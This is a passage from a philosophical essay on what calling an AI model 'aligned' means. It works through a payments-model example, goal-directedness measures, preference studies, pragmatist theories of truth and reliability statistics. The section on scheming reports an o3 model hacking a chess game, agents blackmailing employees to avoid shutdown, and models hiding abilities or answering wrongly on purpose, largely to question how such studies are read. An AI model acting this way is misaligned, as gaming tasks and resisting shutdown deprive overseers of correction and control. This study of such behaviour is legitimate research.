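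Orseau and his coauthors tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. They modeled the triangle either as an agent with the goal of reaching one of the balloons or as a device that reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in the next cell. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods in natural logarithms, so lower is better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
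|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green | 64.5 | 30.3 if the goal may change, 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path makes the agent description more than 900 times as likely as the device description. The slow path to the blue balloon still favors the agent description, by about a quarter of a bit per step, because a simple reactive rule would have trouble reaching the balloon at all. When the triangle changes course, the agent description is favored only if it allows for a change of goal. A description that could add a new goal for every surprise would fit any behavior, so Orseau and colleagues treat each switch as improbable in advance.

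The random path produces a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device. But giving each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would have scored 138.6, better than either description. So a high probability for one description may only mean that the other fit the path worse.

The answer also depends on which candidates the observer allows. The observer classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "it wants to avoid walls" was not among the four goals considered. The choice of alternatives matters even more for a large network. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" takes four words. The goal therefore seems to be the simpler description, unless someone offers a short rule based on training.

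### Goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made random behavior the rival. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, they choose a utility function and consider every level of success that a system could have at it. For each level, they find the policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent agents with the same goal and different degrees of competence. They then pick the one that best predicts the real system and subtract what a uniform guess would have scored:

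MEG(π) = max over π′ of *E* [Σ (log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*k*))].

Here π is the system's actual policy, *E* is the average over its behavior, *d* is the decision it makes in situation *s*, and *k* is the number of options it has. For a single decision, under each candidate π′, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal.

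In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the same 80 percent. This prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 (0.28 bits). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69 (1 bit).

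A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG measures how well the utility function predicts the mouse's behavior, not whether the mouse gets the cheese. Random behavior scores zero, and so does any goal that the system cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to as many as four, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell. The easier a goal is, the more policies reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering just those squares predicted its path better than the goal that had produced the policy.

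MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measure of goal-directedness. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, so there is little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. Someone has to choose outcomes in the world instead, and may overlook the one the system is steering towards. The score also covers only the situations the system meets, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early move takes them to different parts of a grid world.

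### What later measures changed

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG needs a more exact goal than anyone can supply. For a mouse looking for cheese in a grid, the goal would have to specify whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, now or later, and the whole piece or only the protein. They also object that adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This second objection is serious for a model that deals with fraudsters, because they adapt to it. The demand for exactness is less of a problem for a license, which can ignore differences that don't affect payments.

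A low score can also come from lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by first estimating a model's relevant capabilities, then comparing its performance with what full use of those capabilities would have achieved. On the paper's scale, 0 is random performance and 1 is full goal-directedness. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. A score above 1 means that the researchers misjudged the model's capabilities.

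In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids. They told it to reach a goal square one move at a time, gave it ten attempts at each of 300 random grids, and compared its moves with the best available ones. The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. So "it is heading for the goal square" predicted the model's moves about as well after changes that shouldn't matter to something with that goal.

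When they added a locked door that blocked the way and a key to open it, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 percent were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67.3 percent of the time and reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent in the same maze without a key.

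The assigned goal therefore predicts very well whether the model reaches its destination in the easy maze, but less well which mistakes it makes. A forecaster who also assumes that the model tends to move toward keys will do better, though nothing in the task gave it a reason to do so.

Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They recovered a rough map of the grid from these activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fit that map. Knowing the map helps when behavior alone is misleading, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the model's inaccurate map of it.

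### Preferences that carry over to new choices

Outside grids, the best results for the intentional stance come from forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. For each model and domain, it fitted a single utility ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent correctly on average, and never less than 88.9 percent. A forecaster who assigned every prediction a 94.4 percent probability would gain about 0.69 bits per choice over a coin flip. But the predicted pairs were the same kind of question as those used for fitting. The paper also uses the rankings in behavioral experiments, and its subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap".

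A model's choices are more useful for predicting its behavior when it has to carry them out. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even when it would have helped. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues say that training objectives do not explain many of these preferences. If so, predictions based on those objectives would have missed them.

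Some of their labels are more colorful than they need to be. They call models "leisure"-seeking because the models prefer tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write when left to write freely. We could predict the same choices by saying that a model picks the task whose answer it would most readily produce, and the pattern is useful under either description.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) used models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas to infer how they rank 16 values, such as privacy, creativity and care. The rankings predicted risky behavior both in those dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate benchmark. Even a harmless-sounding value like care helped somewhat to predict it. The license reading depends on results like the HarmBench one, where values inferred from one set of cases predict behavior in another.

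Models' internal activations also provide some evidence. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured the task choices of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict how much each model favored a task. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had a large effect on which task the model completed, so the direction was not just correlated with the model's choices. The probe was fitted to the default assistant, but it also predicted preferences when a prompt gave the model a different persona. What a model prefers may depend on the persona, while how it represents those preferences stays partly the same.

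### From answers to actions

A director who sends the payments model a questionnaire about fraud will probably get excellent answers. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that she should draw few conclusions from them. The questionnaires they criticize include the 3,000 dilemmas. They are concerned with agents, meaning models inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that gives a model information, stores its notes and carries out its commands.

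They compare two versions of the same situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads that a company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. In the office version, it receives lunch plans, a fire safety policy, jokes about a rival company and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody points out the dilemma or lists the options. The agent also acts over many steps, sees the results and keeps a memory, and the scaffold prompts it to plan. An inference from the model's answers to its actions has to hold despite all of these differences.

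Prompt sensitivity is a further problem, since models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model's answer to one wording is that it would report a fraud, and its answer to another is that it would stay quiet, at least one answer is wrong about what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests as agents.

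They ran no new experiment, and they call their evidence preliminary. The differences they list don't prove that a model's actions fail to match its answers in any particular case, but they do mean that anyone who infers actions from answers has to justify the inference.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It estimated models' preferences from dedicated questions and then observed the models playing strategic games. Without special instructions, the models favored their own payoffs more, and showed less concern for other players and the environment, than their answers had suggested. The paper then fitted preferences and decision-making tendencies to play in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict play in another. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as assuming that the models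 would pursue their intended priorities almost perfectly.

Some models don't state a preference when asked. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposed a way to measure the gap between the principle a model states and the one that governs its choices in detailed scenarios. It tested the method on three models with a small set of handwritten prompts, and had to leave Claude out of the analysis because it stayed neutral when asked for its principles. A forecaster has no stated goal to check for such a model and can use only its behavior.

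### Beliefs that change with the prompt

To predict what a model will do from its goal, the director also needs to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues show how easily a model's beliefs can change. They told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another developer's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and they had trouble getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

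Smith and colleagues compared this with MASK, a test of honesty that puts models in invented scenes. In one, the model is a secret service agent whose President asks whether the documents in his care are safe. When told to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the role. When asked who had probably written such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. A forecaster therefore has to know whether the prompt changed a model's belief or started a role-play, because two models that both claim a false identity may respond quite differently to the next question.

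Smith and colleagues point out that we can fairly safely assume animals want to feed, flee, fight and mate. We are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of language models. A model that only talks is even harder to interpret, because we can't catch it acting against its words. The payments model is easier in this respect because it moves money, and we can compare those actions with what it says.

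In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter, which looks like deception, but then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plan. That confession would be unlikely if the model wanted to mislead him. It is much less surprising if the model wanted to refuse and also to obey the instruction about the letter. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to leave out the disclaimer, so the example doesn't settle which description is right, but the second predicts the model's behavior better.

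### Scheming or following instructions

Rival descriptions of a model's behavior matter most when the goal attributed to it is alarming. Researchers say a model is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, until a quantitative review of the videos showed that trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The description "he signs until he gets the food" predicted his behavior at least as well as "he is talking".

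Summerfield and colleagues think that many scheming studies skip this comparison. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and took their compliance as a warning that models might hide their abilities. But "models tend to follow instructions" predicts the same answers, so describing the models as hiding their abilities improves the prediction little or not at all. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a harmless story, such as a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If the model wavers just as often in that story, talk of self-preservation doesn't improve the prediction.

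They accept some results. One study had models play chess against a strong program, and they accept that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But they object that the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad moves.

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about contrived scenarios also bears on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who cite a study in which agents blackmailed employees in up to 96 percent of cases to avoid a shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a blackmail experiment whose designers admitted closing off other ways to reach the goal and putting the model under strong pressure. A high rate of blackmail is good evidence of how a model behaves under those conditions, but little evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary office.

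Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage does not predict how he behaves offstage. This is a fair warning against inferring a lasting character from one performance, but it is less reassuring when the model has real tools. If a fraudster's email draws the payments model into playing a role and the model sends him $9,000, the firm loses the money whether or not the model was acting.

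As with Dennett's lectern, a description chosen to fit what has already happened does not count as a successful prediction. Smith and colleagues mention "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning (further training) makes bad behavior spread more widely than one might expect. Saying that the training gave the model a malicious character would have been far more useful before the training than after it.

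On this evidence, descriptions of a model's goals predict its behavior best when it has a clear task within its abilities, or repeats a familiar kind of choice under much the same prompt. They are worse at predicting particular mistakes, whether a model will act as it says, and how it will behave when a prompt changes what it takes to be true. The director would therefore learn more from watching the model handle live invoices for a month, with clerks approving each payment, than from asking questions about its values.

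## What pragmatist accounts of truth make of the claim

Suppose the month of supervised payments goes well, and the finance director wants to tell her board that the vendor's claim is true, not just that nothing has gone wrong yet. On the correspondence theory of truth, a claim is true if it matches how things are, whether or not anyone finds out. Pragmatists think this leaves out what is useful about truth, and they explain truth through what people do when they investigate a claim and act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) traces the approach to the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, whose accounts differ more than their shared label suggests.

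Pragmatist accounts of truth differ in how they treat the following case. The vendor offers models A and B, and both correctly pay or hold all 10,000 old invoices that the firm tests them on. If someone submitted a second copy of a $9,000 invoice that the firm had already paid, model A would hold it and model B would pay it, but neither model has yet been given a second copy. Is it true that both models are aligned with the firm's aim of paying only what it owes?

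### James and the long run

In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, a lecture he published in 1907, James accepts the dictionary definition that a true idea agrees with reality, and asks what this agreement consists in. He answers that a true idea leads people where they need to go. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods sees what looks like a cow path and thinks it leads to a house. If he follows the path and reaches a house, his experience has verified the thought. James holds that ideas *become* true through this process.

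James holds that most of our true ideas are never verified. His example is a clock on the wall of the lecture room. Nobody there has seen its works, but they all take it for a clock and time the lecture by it, and nothing goes wrong. He compares such beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them, although there has to be cash somewhere. One checked specimen can also stand for many others, because things come in kinds. He says that someone who recognizes the kind and acts without checking will be right in ninety-nine emergencies out of a hundred.

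For James, "this model is aligned" is true if the firm can act on it and the payments turn out as expected. The director doesn't have to look inside the model, just as the audience doesn't have to open the clock. Her trust in the model's next decision rests on the 10,000 invoices already checked. But if the model is right ninety-nine times out of a hundred, a firm with 400 invoices a week would still get four wrong decisions a week. She also can't assume that case 10,001 is of the same kind as the others. It looks like an ordinary invoice, and model B would treat it as one.

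Up to case 10,000, acting on the claim works equally well for both models. James thought that when rival theories fit all the known facts, people choose between them by taste, for instance for elegance or economy. Taste is not much help here. "It pays what matches an order" is the more economical description, so a director who liked simple theories would apply it to both models and be wrong about A.

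James writes that the true is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", because a belief that fits all the experience so far may not fit what comes later. When B pays the second copy, the director has to correct her belief, and James thinks she should correct it in the past tense. Later experience can show what *was* true, even if nobody could have known it at the time, so she can now say that B was never fully aligned.

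He compares such cases to Ptolemaic astronomy, which served people well for centuries and which we now call true only within certain borders of experience. On this view, the claim about B would be true of first copies but false beyond them, which comes close to giving the claim a scope.

However, the firm may never receive a second copy. If it retires both models after six months without receiving one, acting on the claim about B will have worked throughout. James has a possible reply, because he also says that truth before verification means verifiability, and a test with a second copy would have refuted the claim about B. But if tests that nobody ran can count against a claim, its truth depends on what *would* happen, which is the view Peirce eventually reached.

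### Peirce's untested diamond

Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) gives a rule for working out what a concept means, which is to list all the effects its object could have on what people experience and do. For Peirce, those effects are the concept's whole meaning. He treats a belief as a habit of action, and he identifies the habit by what it would lead someone to do in any possible circumstances, however improbable. By this standard, models A and B already have different habits.

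A few pages later, though, Peirce suggests the opposite. He says that calling something hard means that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagines a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. Calling that diamond soft would be clumsy but not false, he argues, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact. By this reasoning, if no second copy ever arrives, saying that B would have held one is clumsy but not false.

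Peirce later changed his mind. On a mailing list for Peirce scholars, Gary Richmond (2014) quotes passages from 1905 in which Peirce says that he had gone too far, and that it is "a real fact" that the diamond would resist pressure. He now judges the matter by whether it would have been wise to rely on the diamond resisting a scratch. By the same test, it would have been unwise to rely on B holding second copies, even if none ever came. So on Peirce's later view, A and B differ both before and after case 10,001, and they differ even if it never happens.

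Models are also easier to investigate than Peirce's diamond, which nobody can scratch once it has burned. The firm can keep a copy of B, disconnect it from the bank and give it the same duplicate a thousand times.

Peirce defines truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end, and by "fated" he only means sure to happen. In his example, scientists measure the speed of light using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or laboratory methods, and their results differ at first but converge as the methods improve. With the payments models, one investigator might submit second copies, another might change ledger entries to see whether the decisions change, and a third might study the activations. If B matches orders and ignores debts, their findings should converge on that. What the vendor or the whole industry thinks makes no difference. Peirce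 even allows that stubbornness could keep a wrong opinion in place for as long as the human race lasts.

Facts that nobody can recover are a difficulty for Peirce's account. He mentions the lost books of the ancients, and replies that it is unphilosophical to suppose that any question with a clear meaning would stay unanswered if we investigated it far enough. That seems little more than a hope if the vendor deletes every copy of B and all its training records. The philosopher Cheryl Misak has a more careful version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could. But neither version helps a director decide whether she has inquired enough to sign on Friday.

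### Dewey and present warrant

Dewey was more concerned with that kind of decision. By 1938 he had largely replaced the word "truth" with "warranted assertibility". A claim is warrantedly assertible if it results from properly conducted inquiry. Before the inquiry it is only a proposal, neither true nor false. Dewey's idea of inquiry was broad. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, it includes cooking and repairing small engines, so testing a model on old invoices should qualify.

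The vendor's claim therefore starts as a proposal. After 10,000 correct decisions, the director can assert that the model handles ordinary invoices correctly, but she must be ready to withdraw that claim if later evidence contradicts it. The evidence about A and B is the same, so she can assert the same things about both. If the test included no second copies, it may not warrant any claim about them, and the fact that A would have held one doesn't let her claim more about A. When B pays a second copy, she withdraws her claim about B, but she may still have been right to make it on the evidence she had.

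The three accounts treat the claim "this model would pay only what the firm owes, second copies included" as follows:

| Account | Before case 10,001 | After both models receive the second copy | If no second copy ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | Works equally well for A and B | Was true of A and false of B | No difference, unless tests that nobody ran count |
| Peirce in 1905 | True of A, false of B | True of A, false of B | True of A, false of B |
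| Dewey | Same warrant for A and B | More warrant for A, withdrawn for B | Same warrant for A and B |

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine complained that Dewey had avoided the word "true" and was left to "limp along with warranted belief". The complaint is fair in the payments case. The director wants to know whether the two models differ, and if she could talk only about her warrant, she could not state that question. Hilary Putnam tried to repair the idea by identifying truth with warranted assertibility under *ideal* conditions. He later moved away from this, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could check what the ideal conditions are or whether they hold.

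Huw Price's work on disagreement suggests another reason to keep the idea of truth. Suppose the vendor, citing the 10,000 cases, says that B will hold second copies, and an outside auditor who has studied how B uses the ledger says that B will pay them. Both are sincere and have respectable evidence. If sincerity and evidence were the only standards, neither would have done anything wrong, and they could leave the disagreement unresolved. But they also treat truth as a standard, and they can't both be right about B, so each has a reason to examine the other's evidence.

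The license reading therefore needs both Peirce and Dewey. Whether a license holds good depends on what the model would do anywhere within the scope, which is the kind of question Peirce had in mind in 1905. Dewey's kind of question is whether the evidence someone has now warrants the license. The license for B was bad before anyone could show it, and the director can accept this without claiming to have known it at the time.

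### Russell's objection

Bertrand Russell, one of James's early critics, objected that useful beliefs can be false. *Pragmatist Intelligence* bluntly sums up the view he was attacking as "if it works, it is true", but later mentions putting a clock forward to avoid being late, which is a counterexample. Someone whose clock is ten minutes fast gets to work on time because she believes it is eight o'clock when it is ten to eight. Likewise, the belief that B is aligned might save the firm two clerks' wages and reassure its bank, even though B would still pay the second copy.

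James thought such objections caricatured him. He denied that a belief is true because it is pleasant to hold. He held that a true belief has to fit everything people have already established and whatever they later observe, and he thought this left very little room for wishful thinking. The belief about the time, for example, fails as soon as the person who holds it looks at a station clock. James writes in *What Pragmatism Means*, the second lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), that the true is what proves good to believe "for definite, assignable reasons".

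This answers the crude version of Russell's objection, but there are harder versions. James says that untrue beliefs do harm in the long run, but he never says how long that is. A firm may replace its model within a year, and a false belief about B could easily be harmless for that long. Russell also argued that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. He said it is easier to settle whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing so has had good effects on the whole. The director could find out in an afternoon whether B pays second copies. Finding out whether *believing* in B's alignment benefits the firm overall would take years of accounts and a lot of guesswork about what the clerks would have caught.

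Peirce can give a simpler reply, because usefulness is not part of his definition of truth. The belief that it is eight o'clock would not survive investigation, so it is false even if it is convenient. Dewey can add that no competent inquiry warrants it. James's account is easier to defend if we take it as explaining why people value true ideas rather than what makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that he tends to blur the two.

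The license reading can avoid Russell's objection in much the same way as Peirce does. A license is good only if the model behaves as the license permits people to predict. Savings on wages and a reassured bank are reasons to want the license to be good, but they don't affect whether it is.

### Inference tickets and who answers for them

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called certain statements "inference-tickets". "Glass is brittle", for example, allows anyone who accepts it to infer "the window broke" from "a stone hit the window hard". It does not report an event or, in Ryle's view, a hidden state of the glass. He compared such a statement to a season ticket because it can be used repeatedly. "This model pays only what the firm owes" would then allow the inference from "someone sent a second copy" to "the model held it". That inference is reliable for A but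 not for B, although the statement has the same wording and the same test results behind it in both cases.

The comparison is a little misleading, because a railway issues its tickets and has to honor them, and nobody has that responsibility for "glass is brittle". The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion gives it to the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), Brandom treats an assertion as the smallest piece of language for which a speaker can take responsibility in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". The speaker commits herself to whatever follows from the assertion, and she needs an entitlement to make it, which usually means good enough reasons. If she has one, her hearers can use the claim in their own reasoning and refer any challenge back to her. When the board asks the director why she expects the model to hold second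 copies, she can pass the question on to the vendor.

At case 10,001, a vendor may be committed to a prediction it isn't entitled to make. Suppose the vendor calls B aligned for all invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers. That covers a second copy of a supplier's $9,000 invoice, so the vendor has committed itself to the claim that B will hold it. Whether the vendor is *entitled* to that claim is a separate question, since none of the first 10,000 cases included a second copy. But if B pays the second copy, the vendor can't excuse itself by saying that it never tested such cases, because it should have said so when it made the claim. Misak holds that anyone who asserts something takes on an obligation to specify its consequences, to consider how people could verify it, and to give reasons for it. A vendor that did all this for "aligned" would have supplied most of what a license to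 predict and rely on B has to state.

Having an issuer also helps separate reliance from trust. Annette Baier, in her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, describes how Immanuel Kant's neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were only counting on his routine. The director can rely on B in the same way. She loses money if it fails, but she can rely on it without thinking that it owes her anything or means her well. She has a different relationship with the vendor, which invited her to rely on B and knew that she would act on what it said. If the vendor had no good evidence, she can reasonably feel betrayed. Talk of "trusting the model" tends to obscure this difference by directing her complaint at the software instead of the people who vouched for it.

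### The parts of a license

A license also has to specify whose aims the model is aligned with. As the title of the essay *Aligned To Whom? Notes On A Two-Place Word* suggests, "aligned", like "taller", relates two things. *The self-unalignment problem* sets this out with a system A, a system H that people want A to be aligned with, and a relation *f* between them. Whether A is aligned therefore depends on H as well as on A. In the firm, if the sales staff want an important supplier paid at once and the treasurer wants to keep the cash until the due date, a model that pays early is aligned with the sales staff but not with the treasurer.

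Even when everyone agrees on whose aims count, someone has to decide which behavior shows that a model serves them. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) ask which kinds of behavior count as important in the datasets that put alignment into practice for language models, how those behaviors are defined, and who defines them. In social theory, an "empty signifier" is a word that different groups can fill with different meanings. If the firm doesn't define "what we owe", the vendor's test will use somebody else's definition.

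For the payments model, a full license might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the payments model |
|---|---|
| Model version | The release that the firm tested, with the same instructions and the same access to the order book, ledger and bank account |
| Whose aims | The firm's, as its written payment policy states them: pay what the firm owes, on the due date |
| Tasks | Pay or hold invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers |
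| Conditions | Ledger up to date; supplier's bank details unchanged; no more than 500 invoices a week |
| Degree of reliance | Payment without a clerk's approval, on the assumption of no more than one wrong payment in 1,000 |
| Defeaters | The model pays a second copy; a monthly check finds more errors than the license allows; a test shows that ledger entries make no difference to its decisions |
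| Issuer | The vendor, for the test results and the claim; the finance director, for the decision to stop checking |

An error rate of one wrong payment in 1,000 is less strict than it looks. If the firm paid all 400 weekly invoices, it would make about 21 wrong payments a year. If each was close to the $10,000 limit, the firm could lose just over $200,000 a year at an error rate the license allows. Whether that is acceptable depends on what errors cost the firm, which also affects how much evidence it should ask for before relying on the model.

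The version covers more than the weights, because new instructions or a new tool can change what the same weights do. If the vendor updates the model, the old license doesn't carry over, however small the change looks. A defeater can also be something other than a wrong payment. If the firm finds that ledger entries don't affect the model's decisions, it should withdraw the license before any money is lost, because a model that ignores the ledger can't distinguish a second copy from the first.

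As the table stands, the license holds for A, provided that A also handles everything else in the scope, but fails for B. The firm could change this without altering either model by installing a simple program that rejects any invoice number already marked as paid, and restricting the license to invoices that pass this check. B's weakness would then lie outside the scope, and the firm could use either model. This works only if someone has anticipated second copies of invoices.

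*Aligned To Whom?* takes a pragmatist position but limits it to situations that can be tested. If "can be tested" meant that someone has already run the test, no license would cover tomorrow's invoices. The better interpretation is that someone could run it. Second copies then count even before anyone has thought of them, and A and B already differ, as Peirce came to think. This interpretation still leaves some situations out. For example, it may be impossible to reproduce in a test what the model would do once the last clerk has left and it has some way of noticing. Someone who accepts the essay's limit can decline to call the model aligned or misaligned in that situation, but the director can't decline in the same way, because she relies on the model there when she sends the clerks home.

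### Does this only redefine the word?

Someone who holds the inner-fact reading may reply that this changes the subject. People who ask whether a model is aligned want to know what goals it really has, and they don't learn that from a form with seven entries.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells William James's story about a dispute of this kind. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. His friends argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if this means passing to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Similarly, B is aligned if that means it has never made a wrong payment, but not if that means it never would. Asking which of these the vendor meant hardly changes the subject.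 Still, the story makes the problem look easier than it is, because the director could lose $9,000 by picking the wrong sense of "aligned", while James's friends lost nothing if they picked the wrong sense of "round".

A stronger reply is that the license reading keeps most of the reason for caring about the inner goal. The director cares whether the model has the debt goal or the order-matching goal because the two lead to different payments. If the payments differ anywhere within the license's scope, a license to predict only correct payments already rules out a model that follows the wrong goal. If two goals would never lead to different conduct in any possible circumstances, Peirce would say there is no difference between them to worry about.

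An opponent can go further and argue that a license covering every task and every condition means almost the same as "the model has this goal". I think this has to be conceded. But nobody has evidence for a license that wide, and the two readings differ when the license is narrower. In a firm whose software blocks all second copies, B could fulfil its license for years even though, on the inner-fact reading, it had the wrong goal the whole time.

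The license reading gives "aligned" a narrower meaning than many people expect, and the charge of redefinition is fair when an issuer exploits the difference. A vendor might gather evidence for a narrow license, print only "aligned" in its documents, and let customers take the word as a report on the model's goals. If the vendor printed the scope next to the word, the finance director could at least see that nobody had tried a second copy.

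## What a record without failures shows about similar cases

The firm was unprepared for the second copy because its test had included no second copies. Suppose the finance director now tests the model on 10,000 invoices drawn at random from all those the firm receives, including second copies, and the model decides every one correctly. Suppose also that next year's invoices will come from the same source. Conditions for learning from a record are rarely this good, but 10,000 successes still support less reliance than one might expect.

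### When the arithmetic applies

The usual calculation assumes that the model has the same chance *p* of failing on every new case, and that failing on one case doesn't change its chance of failing on another. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same assumptions. The chance of at least one failure in *n* cases is then

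*P*(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The invoices don't all have to be equally hard. If 1 percent of them are hard and the model gets a tenth of those wrong, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a randomly drawn invoice wrong. That chance stays the same until the vendor updates the model, someone rewrites its instructions, or the mix of invoices changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehavior in ChatGPT week by week and found that rates often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, though changes that OpenAI made to the instructions may explain part of this.

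Cases aren't independent when they share a cause of error. If all invoices from one supplier use the same template, the model may read all of them correctly or none. In the extreme case, 10,000 invoices from 200 suppliers amount to only 200 trials. Running the same 2,000 invoices five times only tests whether the model's answers vary, so it doesn't produce 10,000 trials. An agent that keeps notes can carry a mistake from one payment into the next, and a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again.

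### The rule of three

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95 percent upper bound, the director looks for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
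|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0015 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The firm's original 2,000 invoices were too few for a license that allows one wrong payment in 1,000, even for ordinary invoices. The larger test is enough, but at 400 invoices a week, its result is still consistent with about six wrong decisions a year. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, or about 144 years of the firm's invoices.

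The bound of 300 failures in a million is the highest rate that the record does not rule out at this level of confidence. It is not an estimate of the model's true failure rate, which may be zero. If one of the 10,000 trials had failed, the bound could still be calculated, and it would rise from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

### The chance that the next run is clean too

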